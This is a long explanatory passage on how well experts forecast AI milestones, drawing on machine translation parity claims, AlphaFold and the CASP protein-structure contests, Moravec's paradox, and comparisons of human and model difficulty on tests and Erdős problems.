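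In 2018 a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan claimed to have reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for machine and human translations. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who judged one sentence at a time.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk tested the claim later that year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They showed professional translators Microsoft's translations and human ones, either as single sentences or as whole articles. The translators' judgments of which translation conveyed the meaning better depended on how much text they saw.

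| What the translators saw | Preferred the machine | Preferred the human | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Whole articles | 37% | 52% | 11% |

On fluency, the professionals preferred the human version in both conditions. Some mistakes can't be seen in a single sentence, such as when a translation gives one company three different names.

Antonio Toral and colleagues found another problem the same year. Half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test were translations from English, and such sentences are simpler and easier to translate back. Human translators still did better on the sentences originally written in Chinese.

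Results also depend on who does the judging. In 2019, raters at WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, scored a Facebook system above the human translation from English to German. Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark the errors in output from the 2020 competition's systems, with the surrounding text in view. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, including in cases where crowd workers had not. Microsoft's result held under its own definition, but that definition left out much of what professional translators are paid to do.

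When translating news between major languages, the best systems now come so close to professionals that they are hard to tell apart with ordinary tests. The findings of the 2025 competition were subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". The organisers chose harder material, supplied whole documents of several paragraphs, and had professional annotators mark the errors.

Literary translation has stayed difficult for longer. Bar-Hillel's *Can Translation Be Mechanized* (1954) listed what the translator of a novel needs, including knowledge of the author's life and times, imagination and some creative ability. In 2024, Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger compared literary translations by professionals and language models. They found the professionals consistently better, because the models translated more literally and with less variety. Models have improved since then, so the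 size of the gap today is uncertain.

### What experts forecast in 2016

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016, a few months before Google announced its neural system. Three of the survey's 32 milestones concerned translation. The median forecast was 8 years for translating most kinds of text in popular languages about as well as a fluent person unskilled at translating. It was 10 years for learning from subtitled films to translate speech in a new language, and almost 17 years for translating a newly discovered language using one bilingual document like the Rosetta Stone.

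The first forecast was roughly right. By 2024, language models could translate most everyday texts between popular languages at least as well as an untrained bilingual person. But the paper's summary shortened the milestone to "translating languages (by 2024)" and said AI would outperform humans at it, so a reader could easily have thought the experts meant professionals. If the standard is professional translators of novels, the forecast looks too early.

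The Rosetta Stone milestone may also be easier than expected. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated into Kalamang almost as well as a person who had studied the same material, though it did worse in the other direction. This did not meet the milestone, because a grammar book is much more help than a single document. But it shows that a shortage of translated text, the main weakness of the statistical and neural methods, is less of a barrier for a model already trained on many other languages.

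The researchers had an advantage over Bar-Hillel because neural translation already existed in laboratories in 2016. They were judging how far a known method would go, while he had to allow for methods that nobody had invented.

### What Bar-Hillel could have known

Bar-Hillel's reason passes the test for explanations better than most. He published it decades before the outcome, made it the centre of his argument, and judged success less likely than his rivals did because of it. He was right that choosing the correct sense of a word takes knowledge of the world, and that the programs of the 1950s would fail without it. But within a few paragraphs he went from saying "I know of no program" that could choose the correct sense to claiming that no imaginable program could. In 1962, he wrote in *The Future of Machine Translation* that the quality of machine translation "will never approach that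 of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

Bar-Hillel had put it much better earlier, in *Machine Translation* (1953). He wrote that fully automatic, accurate translation seemed out of the question in the near future, and that it would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that improved by learning, or some combination of the two. Modern systems use both. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 1.1 trillion bits, though smaller translation systems use much less.

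People in 1953 had little reason to expect a trillion bits of storage. The IBM 701 that ran the Georgetown demonstration could hold about 370,000 bits in the memory and drum that the program used, and a trillion bits is almost three million times as much. Gordon Moore did not publish his observation about the growth of computer chips until 1965. Home computers had trillion-bit disks by the early 2000s.

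Computing speed was an even bigger obstacle than storage. The 701 could do 2,000 multiplications a second, so a training run of 10¹⁸ multiplications, which is small by today's standards, would have taken it about 16 million years. Text was cheap by comparison. Bar-Hillel quoted an estimate of a quarter of a cent a word for typing Russian in machine-readable form. At that rate, 100 million words would have cost $250,000, a sixth of what he thought the United States spent on machine translation in 1958. He considered the estimate too low, but a government could have paid even several times that price. It still would have had no machine able to learn from the text.

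Bar-Hillel was therefore right to call translation by learning machines "premature" in 1962. He had seen early programs that learned, and Macklovitch quotes his warning that it would be "disastrous to extrapolate" from them to translation. His mistake was to drop the condition that the machines could not learn. In his 1960 survey he still wrote that machines unable to learn would never consistently produce high-quality translations, but he left learning machines out of his conclusions. He also dismissed much of the work on language statistics as a leftover from an earlier fashion.

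He could have avoided this without foreseeing neural networks by repeating his 1953 forecast that good automatic translation would have to wait for enormous storage or for machines that learn. Readers of the 1962 article would then have had two developments to watch for, instead of no reason to keep watching.

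## Protein structure prediction: a problem solved sooner than expected

A protein has far too many possible shapes to find its folded one by trying them at random. This observation, known as Levinthal's paradox, made predicting protein shapes look harder than it was. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes in a blind test called CASP14 about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, years before specialists expected it.

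### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Most chains are a few hundred amino acids long and fold into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. An antibody, for example, can grip a virus because its tips fit part of the virus's surface. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but measuring a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so they wanted computers to work out the shape from the order.

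Experiments by the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen around 1960 suggested that this was possible in principle. Anfinsen studied ribonuclease, an enzyme with 124 amino acids. Four chemical bridges, each joining two amino acids called cysteines, help hold it in shape. His team used chemicals to unfold the enzyme and break the bridges, and it stopped working. When they removed the chemicals, the chains refolded and recovered nearly all their activity. Eight cysteines can pair in 105 ways, so random pairing would have produced the right bridges in only about 1% of the chains. No living cell was present to help, so the order of the amino acids must have determined the shape.

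Anfinsen's work didn't explain how a chain finds its shape. In 1968 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that it can't do so by trying every possible shape. In the usual version of the argument, a chain has 100 amino acids, each of which can sit in three positions, so there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying ten trillion of them every second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. Levinthal concluded that a protein must follow a specific pathway to its final shape.

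Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, call this conclusion a fallacy, because a chain's energy falls as it folds, which guides it towards the right shape. Similarly, nobody could open a lock with 100 three-position dials by trying every combination, but if each dial clicked in the right position, anyone could open it in at most 300 tries.

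Levinthal's argument was about how a chain finds its shape, which a computer doesn't have to know to predict the shape. We can predict that a marble dropped into a bowl will end up at the bottom without working out its path. A program can learn from proteins whose shapes are already known, much as translation programs learn from translators' choices. But Levinthal's argument prompted decades of research on folding pathways, and a number like 10⁴⁷ makes it natural to assume that a program must either search through shapes or imitate the physics of folding.

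### The blind test

In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which has tested prediction methods every two years since. Laboratories supply the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures they are about to work out or have not yet published, so predictors can't adjust their methods to fit the answers. Research groups usually have three weeks to submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with the laboratory results.

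CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted structure over the measured one and calculates the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, roughly the width of an atom. The score is the average of the four percentages. If 40% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 70.

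Random predictions score about 20, and predictions that score above 50 usually get the overall fold right. Laboratory measurements contain errors too, so a prediction that scores above about 90 is roughly as accurate as a measurement.

### A plateau and two jumps

The hardest CASP proteins to predict are those that don't resemble any known structure. The best clue to their shapes came from evolution. Many species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one bigger, the protein may stop working unless the other gets smaller. Amino acids that touch therefore tend to change together over time, a pattern known as covariation. A program that finds such pairs in related sequences can predict which parts of the chain touch.

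In 1994, researchers proposed predicting which amino acids in a protein touch by finding positions that mutate together, and CASP began testing such predictions in 1996. After some early progress, accuracy stayed at about 20% from 2000 to 2014, even though biologists were collecting huge numbers of new sequences. Better statistical methods then more than doubled accuracy, and neural networks raised it again.

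| CASP year | Accuracy of the most confident contact predictions | Best structures for the hardest proteins (GDT_TS) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014 | About 20% | Almost flat for the ten years before 2012 |
| 2016 | Just under 50% | About 40 |
| 2018 | About 70% | About 60 |
| 2020 | No further improvement | About 85 |

The 2016 score comes from a blog post, *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), and the later ones come from Kryshtafovych and colleagues, so the column is only a rough guide.

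DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered CASP for the first time in 2018 and won with a program called AlphaFold. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, by Senior, Evans and colleagues, explains that AlphaFold's neural network predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, whereas most earlier programs had predicted only whether two amino acids touched. In 2020 DeepMind returned with AlphaFold 2, a largely new design, which scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the test proteins. Other groups beat it on only four proteins.

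Anyone who had followed only the accuracy of contact predictions would have seen no progress between 2018 and 2020. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that researchers had turned to predicting distances instead.

### What specialists expected

Before 2018, specialists rarely seem to have published a date by which they expected a solution, but they left a better record of what they thought it would require. In 1999 IBM announced a five-year, $100 million project to build a supercomputer, Blue Gene, that would simulate how proteins fold. In 2008 CASP added a category for improving rough predictions, on the assumption that learning from known structures could never reach atomic accuracy without help from physics. The 2020 results suggested this assumption was wrong.

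Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who was developing his own prediction program, wrote an essay after each of DeepMind's entries. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), he calculated that AlphaFold had advanced about 1.8 times as far as the field usually did between rounds. If that trend continued, he thought, predictors might average about 85 on the hardest proteins in four years, and people could then call the problem solved for a protein's overall shape. But he saw no good reason to expect this without new ideas. He also thought that some people had left the conference too optimistic, since DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

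In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi wrote that when he heard DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed it had reached a median score of about 80, which would have been two years ahead of his forecast. The actual median was 92.4. He wrote that in 2018 he had expected most proteins to score above 90 only in the late 2020s, and might even have said that such accuracy was impossible without simulating the physics.

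He hadn't published the late-2020s date, so it comes from his memory. If that memory shifted towards the outcome, as the students' memories did after Nixon's trips, his original forecast was even later.

Some people on Twitter quoted the 2018 essay as proof that he had predicted the result. He replied that he "most certainly had not". He had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, but AlphaFold 2 achieved 1.6 in 2020. The second-best group in 2020 was about where he had expected the field to be, so his forecast was fairly accurate for the field apart from DeepMind.

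Automatic-ally's much cruder reasoning came closer. The blogger noted in December 2018 that the score had just risen from 40 to about 58, so two more improvements of that size would take it to about 100. At one improvement per round, it would get there in 2022. An expert could reasonably have objected that the last few points would be the hardest to gain. The same method would also have failed badly in 2012, when scores were flat and it would have predicted no progress.

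The organisers were also surprised and, according to Science magazine, wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. Andrei Lupas, a German biologist and one of the assessors, gave the predictors a protein whose structure his own group had been trying to work out for ten years. His team used AlphaFold 2's prediction to make sense of their X-ray data in half an hour. Moult told Nature that "in some sense the problem is solved." The structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan said that the advance had come decades before many in the field would have predicted, which may be true, though few of them had written their predictions down.

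### The ingredients

It is now easy to list what made AlphaFold 2 possible. The Protein Data Bank, a public database where laboratories had deposited structures since 1971, held about 170,000 by 2020. Related protein sequences contained evolutionary clues to structure. CASP gave researchers a shared benchmark. Finally, researchers had developed attention, a technique first used in machine translation that lets a neural network learn which parts of its input matter most at each step.

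AlphaFold 2 first finds sequences related to the protein. One part of the network compares them to work out which amino acids lie close together, and another turns the result into atom positions. *AlphaFold 2 is here* explains that the program then feeds its answer back in and improves it. The 2018 program predicted distances and then used a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted them. With the new design, DeepMind could train almost the whole system to get the final shape right.

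Most of these ingredients were available during the plateau, so they can't explain why the breakthrough came in 2020. The database and the blind test were in place by 1994, and CASP was using its GDT_TS score by 2000. In 1994 researchers identified covariation as a way to find contacts, but after 14 years without improvement it must have looked unpromising. In 2018 AlQuraishi even described the database as an obstacle, writing that new structures weren't appearing any faster, so waiting would not help. DeepMind solved the problem two years later, when the database had grown by less than a fifth.

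Attention fits the timing better, because networks that relied almost entirely on it first appeared in 2017. Earlier forecasters could not have known how well such networks would work. But attention alone wasn't enough either. AlQuraishi had built a program that, like AlphaFold 2, went straight from the sequence to a finished shape. It left out most of the evolutionary clues, which he later thought may have been a strategic mistake, and it did poorly in 2018.

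None of the specialists whose forecasts are described here named the full list as sufficient, and some expected to need physics as well. AlQuraishi was right that the field needed new ideas, but that did not help predict when somebody would have them.

New ideas can also look easier afterwards than they were. Nearly everyone in the field, including DeepMind at first, had assumed that turning predicted distances into a shape required a complicated procedure. Midway through the 2018 contest, AlphaFold's designers found that a simple procedure worked as well as the complicated ones everybody used. AlQuraishi warned then that the simplicity of the idea could hide how hard it had been to reach. By 2021 David Baker's group was reporting accuracy close to AlphaFold 2's, but its researchers had the great advantage of knowing that a solution existed.

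Later failures give better evidence of which ingredients were essential. RNA, a relative of DNA, also folds into shapes, but the same methods predict them poorly. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), a review of the 2024 round, gives the shortage of known RNA structures as the most likely reason, though it doesn't rule out that RNA is simply harder to predict. The Protein Data Bank added only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

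General-purpose AI agents depend on the databases too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that agents predicted protein structures reasonably well when they could look up known sequences and structures, but much worse when they couldn't.

### What AlphaFold 2 left unsolved

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein chain's final structure but not how the chain folds into it, so it did not answer Levinthal's question. AlQuraishi wrote in 2020 that explaining how proteins fold might take five years, ten, or a hundred.

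He also wasn't sure how well the program would predict the effects of mutations, many of which cause disease. AlphaFold 2 relies on a family of related sequences, and changing one amino acid hardly changes that family. In 2022 Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters tested AlphaFold 2 on mutations known to disrupt a protein's structure, and it still predicted something close to the normal shape.

Anfinsen had assumed that each sequence has one working shape, but many proteins switch between several, and some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. CASP's 2024 round included ten molecules or complexes with more than one shape. The assessors counted five partial successes, and only one of those included an accurate prediction of a shape that was not already known.

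Most proteins work by joining with others. In 2020 AlQuraishi predicted that going from single proteins to predicting the structures of these complexes would be easier than reaching AlphaFold 2 had been. He recognised that a shortage of measured complexes might be a serious problem but wouldn't bet on it. Accuracy rose enormously in 2022, which supported his prediction, but there was little progress in 2024. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the complexes that year were very hard, and that each group got only about a quarter of those right. AlQuraishi, who in 2018 had been too pessimistic about single proteins, may have been too optimistic about complexes.

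The hardest complexes to predict were often antibodies bound to their targets. The body makes new antibodies within weeks of an infection, so an antibody and its target have not evolved together long enough to leave a pattern of covariation. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* links AlphaFold 2's lower accuracy on such pairs to this missing evolutionary signal. The most successful group in 2024 combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method but still did badly on three of the eight cases. Physics, which specialists had wrongly thought essential for predicting single proteins, may be useful for these complexes.

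Drug designers need to know where a small molecule will bind to a protein and how strongly. When research groups ranked molecules by binding strength in 2024, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.42 with the measured order, where 1 would be a perfect match. Giving them the measured structures didn't improve the rankings, so a lack of accurate structures can't have been the main problem.

CASP (2026) chose the categories for its latest round, CASP17, to encourage breakthroughs in areas where deep learning has not yet produced them, including antibodies, RNA and proteins with several shapes. The results came out at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a Xinhua news report, 毛 and 杨 (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including immune complexes. The team's program runs several prediction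 systems side by side and picks the best result. The report gives rankings but not scores, so the winning predictions may still have been inaccurate.

### Did "solved" change its meaning?

Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe two objections that some scientists raised to calling the problem solved. A protein folds without using the sequences of its relatives, so a true solution should not need them either. It should also include the process of folding. AlphaFold 2 does not meet the second demand and partly meets the first. Its accuracy in 2020 did not drop for proteins with few known relatives, but DeepMind's own larger test found that it did drop for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences.

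The CASP contest had always asked for the final structure and allowed predictors to use related proteins, so AlphaFold 2 succeeded on the contest's existing terms. People also did not lower the bar once they knew the result. In 2018, before AlphaFold 2 existed, AlQuraishi had set an average score of about 85 on the hardest proteins as the threshold for calling the overall shape solved, and AlphaFold 2 roughly reached it. By a looser standard, the problem was solved earlier. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the best methods had already met the classical definition in 2018 by getting the fold right for most proteins, though AlQuraishi had said in 2018 that the problem was not solved.

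The word "solved" covered less than many people outside the field assumed. According to the International Union of Crystallography's *DeepMind and CASP14*, a 2020 press release pointed out that the test proteins were single proteins or parts of them, not complexes. Most headlines also used the phrase "protein folding", which suggests the process by which a protein takes its shape, but AlphaFold 2 predicts the final structure without simulating that process.

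AlQuraishi defended the word "solved" by distinguishing scientific problems from engineering ones. Experts know which pieces they need to solve an engineering problem, even if assembling them takes years, but they don't know the route to solving a scientific problem, so it could take a year or a century. In 2020, he thought most of what remained, including complexes, had become engineering. Progress on complexes and RNA had stalled in 2024, which makes that look doubtful, because nobody yet knows whether more data will be enough.

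CASP has since changed what it tests. After 2020 it dropped three categories, including contact prediction, and added four, according to *New prediction categories in CASP15*. For 2026, CASP told laboratories that a structure is probably too easy to include if AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, can model it well. This makes sense for a contest meant to push the field forward, but average scores from 2026 will not be comparable with those from 2020. Someone who looked only at the 2026 scores could easily conclude that AI is bad at predicting protein structures.

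## What is hard for people and what is hard for machines

Driving looked within reach of machines partly because almost any adult can learn it, while predicting protein structures looked out of reach partly because trained biologists could spend years measuring a single structure. In both cases, using human difficulty to estimate machine difficulty misled forecasters. Two examples can't show how often this happens, and for some kinds of task human difficulty is quite a good guide.

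### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, but hard or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make their brains extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still slow and clumsy at it. A machine therefore has much less human skill to match in algebra than in catching a ball, although algebra feels harder to people.

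Another explanation is that people can't describe how they do some of the things they find easy. Someone can write down the steps of long division but can't say how they recognise their mother's face. Programmers in the 1980s had to spell out every step, so they could automate only what they could describe. If this were the full explanation, the paradox should have faded once machines learned from examples, and for faces and speech it largely did.

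The paradox has lasted longer in robotics, perhaps because there is less data to learn from. The internet holds a vast amount of written reasoning but hardly any record of what a hand feels while folding a shirt. A forecaster could reasonably use the paradox to predict trouble with a milestone that depends on handling objects. It is much less useful for predicting how long the trouble will last, since recognising faces was always easy for people and later became easy for machines too.

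The paradox is easy to overstate because people mostly notice the surprising cases. They rarely write about tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's earthquakes. To find out how well human difficulty predicts machine difficulty, researchers have to measure both across a wide range of tasks, including the unsurprising ones.

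### Estimating difficulty from the brain

Erdil used Moravec's paradox in his 2025 argument for judging tasks from first principles. He complained that extrapolation makes people expect future AI to be a better version of present AI. He thought it worked well for tasks AI could already do to some extent, but badly for tasks it couldn't do at all. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote in an influential economics paper that computers could do only what programmers could specify in advance. Within a few years neural networks were learning tasks that nobody could specify. Economists then began to describe AI as a machine for making cheap predictions, just before it started writing essays and programs.

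For those tasks he started from the human brain, which proves that a solution exists. He listed four things that should be enough to build a network that matches people at any mental task:

- Computing power of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what the brain uses.
- About 10²⁴ operations for training, because a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30.
- A learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, the limit set by the size of the human genome, which takes far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations to discover, the limit set by the physics of evolution.
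- As much training data as a person meets in a lifetime.

By March 2025, developers could supply all of these except the algorithm for most tasks. Erdil guessed that they had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total, and that this total would grow about a thousandfold by 2030. He assumed that the right algorithm was equally likely to turn up at each power of ten between the current total and 10⁴⁵. The thousandfold increase would cover three of the roughly fifteen powers of ten left, which gave a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He halved this to 10% to allow for mistakes in the model.

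This calculation can't be used to predict which task AI will match people at first, because the same brain does all of them and the limits are the same for each. To predict the order, Erdil relied on Moravec's paradox. He expected AI to match people first at tasks where it has more data than they do and where evolution has helped them least. Scientific reasoning fits that description, although a well-known 2023 study of which jobs language models could affect had treated scientific skill as a sign that a job would resist automation. The mathematical results of 2026 support Erdil's view on this point. But he had no way to measure how much evolution had helped people with a particular task, so his argument gives a rough order and no dates.

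### Question by question

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared difficulty for people with difficulty for language models on thousands of individual test questions. They collected answers from more than 4,000 models to each of six sets of questions, and estimated how hard each question was for models using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the version they used, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)), where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal the chance is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher it is 73%. The estimates of θ and β are the values that best fit all the answers at once.

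They then checked whether β matched the usual human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps and answer length. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Most correlations were close to zero. The table gives the two highest, along with results for the same measures on other questions.

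| Human measure | Questions | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | Competition mathematics | 0.56 |
| Number of reasoning steps | School word problems | 0.49 |
| Number of reasoning steps | Competition mathematics | −0.08 |
| Length of the answer | Advanced questions in many subjects | −0.28 |

So the number of steps predicted which problems models failed on in school mathematics, but not in the other kind. A forecaster who had checked only the school problems would have trusted the measure too much.

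However, none of the study's human measures records how often people got a question wrong. A school grade shows when pupils learn something, and the length of an answer is only a rough stand-in for effort. Kordi and colleagues showed that these common substitutes work badly, but did not test whether people's error rates would work better.

Models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. When Kordi and colleagues tested a newer family of models that were not used to produce the ratings, its accuracy fell steadily from the questions rated easiest to those rated hardest. Earlier models' mistakes probably predict what the next model will get wrong better than an expert's opinion of the question does.

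*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with nine language models at labelling texts, ranking search results and judging how similar sentences were. Across 19 combinations of task and language, human and model scores had a moderate correlation of 0.52. With so few data points, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The study also compared scores on whole tasks, and people and models can find the same tasks hard while getting different questions wrong.

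Some tasks were hard for people only because the official answers were doubtful. On one set of short messages labelled by emotion, human annotators matched the official label 45.8% of the time, while the best of a separate group of text-analysis models matched it 87.1% of the time. In one message, somebody felt foolish when customers made dull jokes, which could count as sadness, anger or surprise. El Assadi and colleagues thought the models had learned the labellers' habits. Beating humans on that test would have meant very little as a milestone.

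*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) found no link in a narrower setting. It combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked schoolchildren's short written answers. How hard a question was for people to mark, measured by how well human markers agreed with each other, had no detectable effect on how well the models did. Some of the questions that people found easiest to mark were the hardest for models. One possible reason is that children spell words the way they sound, which teachers can read easily but which looks very little like the text that models learn from. However, all 890 results came from the same ten questions, so the analysis could have missed a weak or moderate effect.

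### Human working time

METR's time horizons depend on difficulty for people being a good guide to difficulty for AI, at least in software. For its 2025 paper, METR used about 170 tasks that take skilled people from a few seconds to many hours, and timed people on most of them. It then fitted a curve to each AI model's success rate against the time tasks take people, and defined the model's horizon as the time at which the curve crossed 50%. The logarithm of human time explained 83% of the variation in how often models succeeded on a task. The models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that take a person less than four minutes, and rarely completed those that take more than four hours.

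This is a far closer match than any Kordi and colleagues found, probably in part because METR's tasks cover a wider range. Height predicts weight well in a group that includes toddlers and adults, but much less well among adults of similar height. If the lengths of METR's tasks had varied only a fifth as much on the logarithmic scale, with everything else unchanged, human time would have explained about 16% of the variation, a correlation of 0.4. Questions in a single exam differ far less than METR's tasks, so human difficulty could matter just as much there and still produce a weak correlation. A narrower range can't explain the negative correlations, though.

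The time a task takes people therefore helps forecasters tell whether it is minutes or weeks of human work beyond what AI can do, but it is much less useful for ranking two tasks that each take an afternoon.

Daniel Litt disliked solving time as a measure of difficulty because contests and research careers make different demands. In his interview with Epoch AI, he raised the deeper objection that mathematical difficulty may not be a single quantity. He thought some mathematicians were far better than him overall, but that he had proved theorems they probably couldn't have proved in the same time, because they think differently. He suggested treating a model as one more mathematician with its own strengths. If he is right, how long a person takes to solve a research problem depends mostly on who tries it.

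Litt acknowledged that time matters. He thought that a new technique might come from combining a hundred known things, and that this takes months of thinking about a problem, but he didn't know whether time was the only thing needed.

Litt also gave an example of machine difficulty that people can forecast well. Some problems in number theory need only a computer search, but one too large for today's machines. Specialists estimate the size of the search, assume that computing power will keep growing at its usual rate, and predict the year the search will be finished. He said these predictions are reasonably accurate. They work because the method is already known, which is rarely true of an AI milestone.

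### Ratings made before the answer

Mathematicians often say how hard or important a problem is long before anyone solves it, so AI's recent progress offers a test of their judgement. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of mathematical problems and offered cash for solving many of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the prizes ranged from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for problems he thought important or difficult. The prizes are only a rough guide to difficulty, because an important problem can turn out to be easy.

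Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. In August 2026 it had 565 solved and 652 open. But a problem listed as open was not always hard. On Christmas morning in 2025, an undergraduate announced that AI had solved problem 333, and a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. A Google DeepMind team ran its AI on 700 problems listed as open, solved four, and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more.

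In the first months of 2026, AI mostly solved the easier problems, as a difficulty rating would suggest. Many were obscure problems that nobody had worked on seriously, and they needed only small changes to familiar techniques. Some of the apparent difficulty for machines also came from how the prompts were worded. The undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, and his friend Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier.

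*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 of the 652 open Erdős problems. Bloom picked the ones he considered most difficult and interesting, each of which would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved it. He included many problems with large prizes from Erdős, but also many with none, and he left out some with large prizes, so the two did not fully agree about which problems mattered. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

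On September 1, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) called AI breakthroughs on such problems "real but still fairly uncommon". Five weeks later, OpenAI released results from a stronger internal model. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), and many of the solutions came from that release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

The problems Bloom thought hardest do not seem to have been the hardest for AI. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. If anything, Bloom's problems were solved more often, though the two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the 17 solved problems from his selection include solutions from outside OpenAI and the 372 include partial ones. Erdős's favourite subjects, number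 theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), are ones where AI is strong. Difficulty for people may even have helped, since the hardest problems attracted the most earlier work, and a model can build on decades of partial results.

Leech and colleagues also found that only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples, single cases that prove a general statement false. A few months earlier, the mathematician Dan Romik had predicted in commentary published in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that for at least a year AI's breakthroughs would be fairly short and lean heavily towards counterexamples and rare objects. Most of the 372 results are not important enough to test his forecast, which covered only breakthroughs. But the resolution of the Riemann hypothesis in November was neither short nor a counterexample.

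### Significance tiers

In early 2026, Epoch AI started FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate benchmark of unsolved problems, and asked the mathematicians who contributed them for ratings in advance. They rated how much a solution to each problem would matter, using four tiers: moderately interesting, solid result, major advance or breakthrough. For difficulty, they estimated how many mathematicians had seriously tried the problem, and how long the person best suited to it would need for a 50% chance of success. Their time estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* notes that the contributors thought these times were quite possibly "no better than noise".

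The first problem that Epoch AI counted as solved by AI came from the lowest tier. It was a question about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points, and Barreto and Price solved it with GPT-5.4 Pro. Will Brian, who contributed the problem, had predicted that a solution would be publishable in a specialist journal and fairly likely to raise new questions, and Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that his view held up. A first solution from the lowest tier is weak support for the tiers. According to the blog post *Moderately Interesting*, four of the 15 problems then on the list were in that tier, so a problem picked at random would have come from it 27% of the time.

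By August a team of mathematicians working with AI had solved a problem two tiers higher, which asked for a polynomial whose roots have a particular rare set of symmetries, called M₂₃. Epoch AI first recorded this as a human solution, because one of the team said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September Epoch added a "human + AI" label and suggested counting such cases as AI solutions. The ratings can't be scored without first deciding whether to count such solutions as the AI's, and the people closest to the work could not settle that.

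### Judging difficulty afterwards

Other mathematicians support Litt's remark that difficulty is perhaps best judged after the fact. Bloom wrote in the same Epoch AI commentary that mathematicians have often been wrong about how hard a problem was, and found out only when someone discovered a short, elegant proof. Litt added that many of the benchmark's problems "can only really be evaluated in retrospect", because people have to see whether the solution contains a new idea or only more computing.

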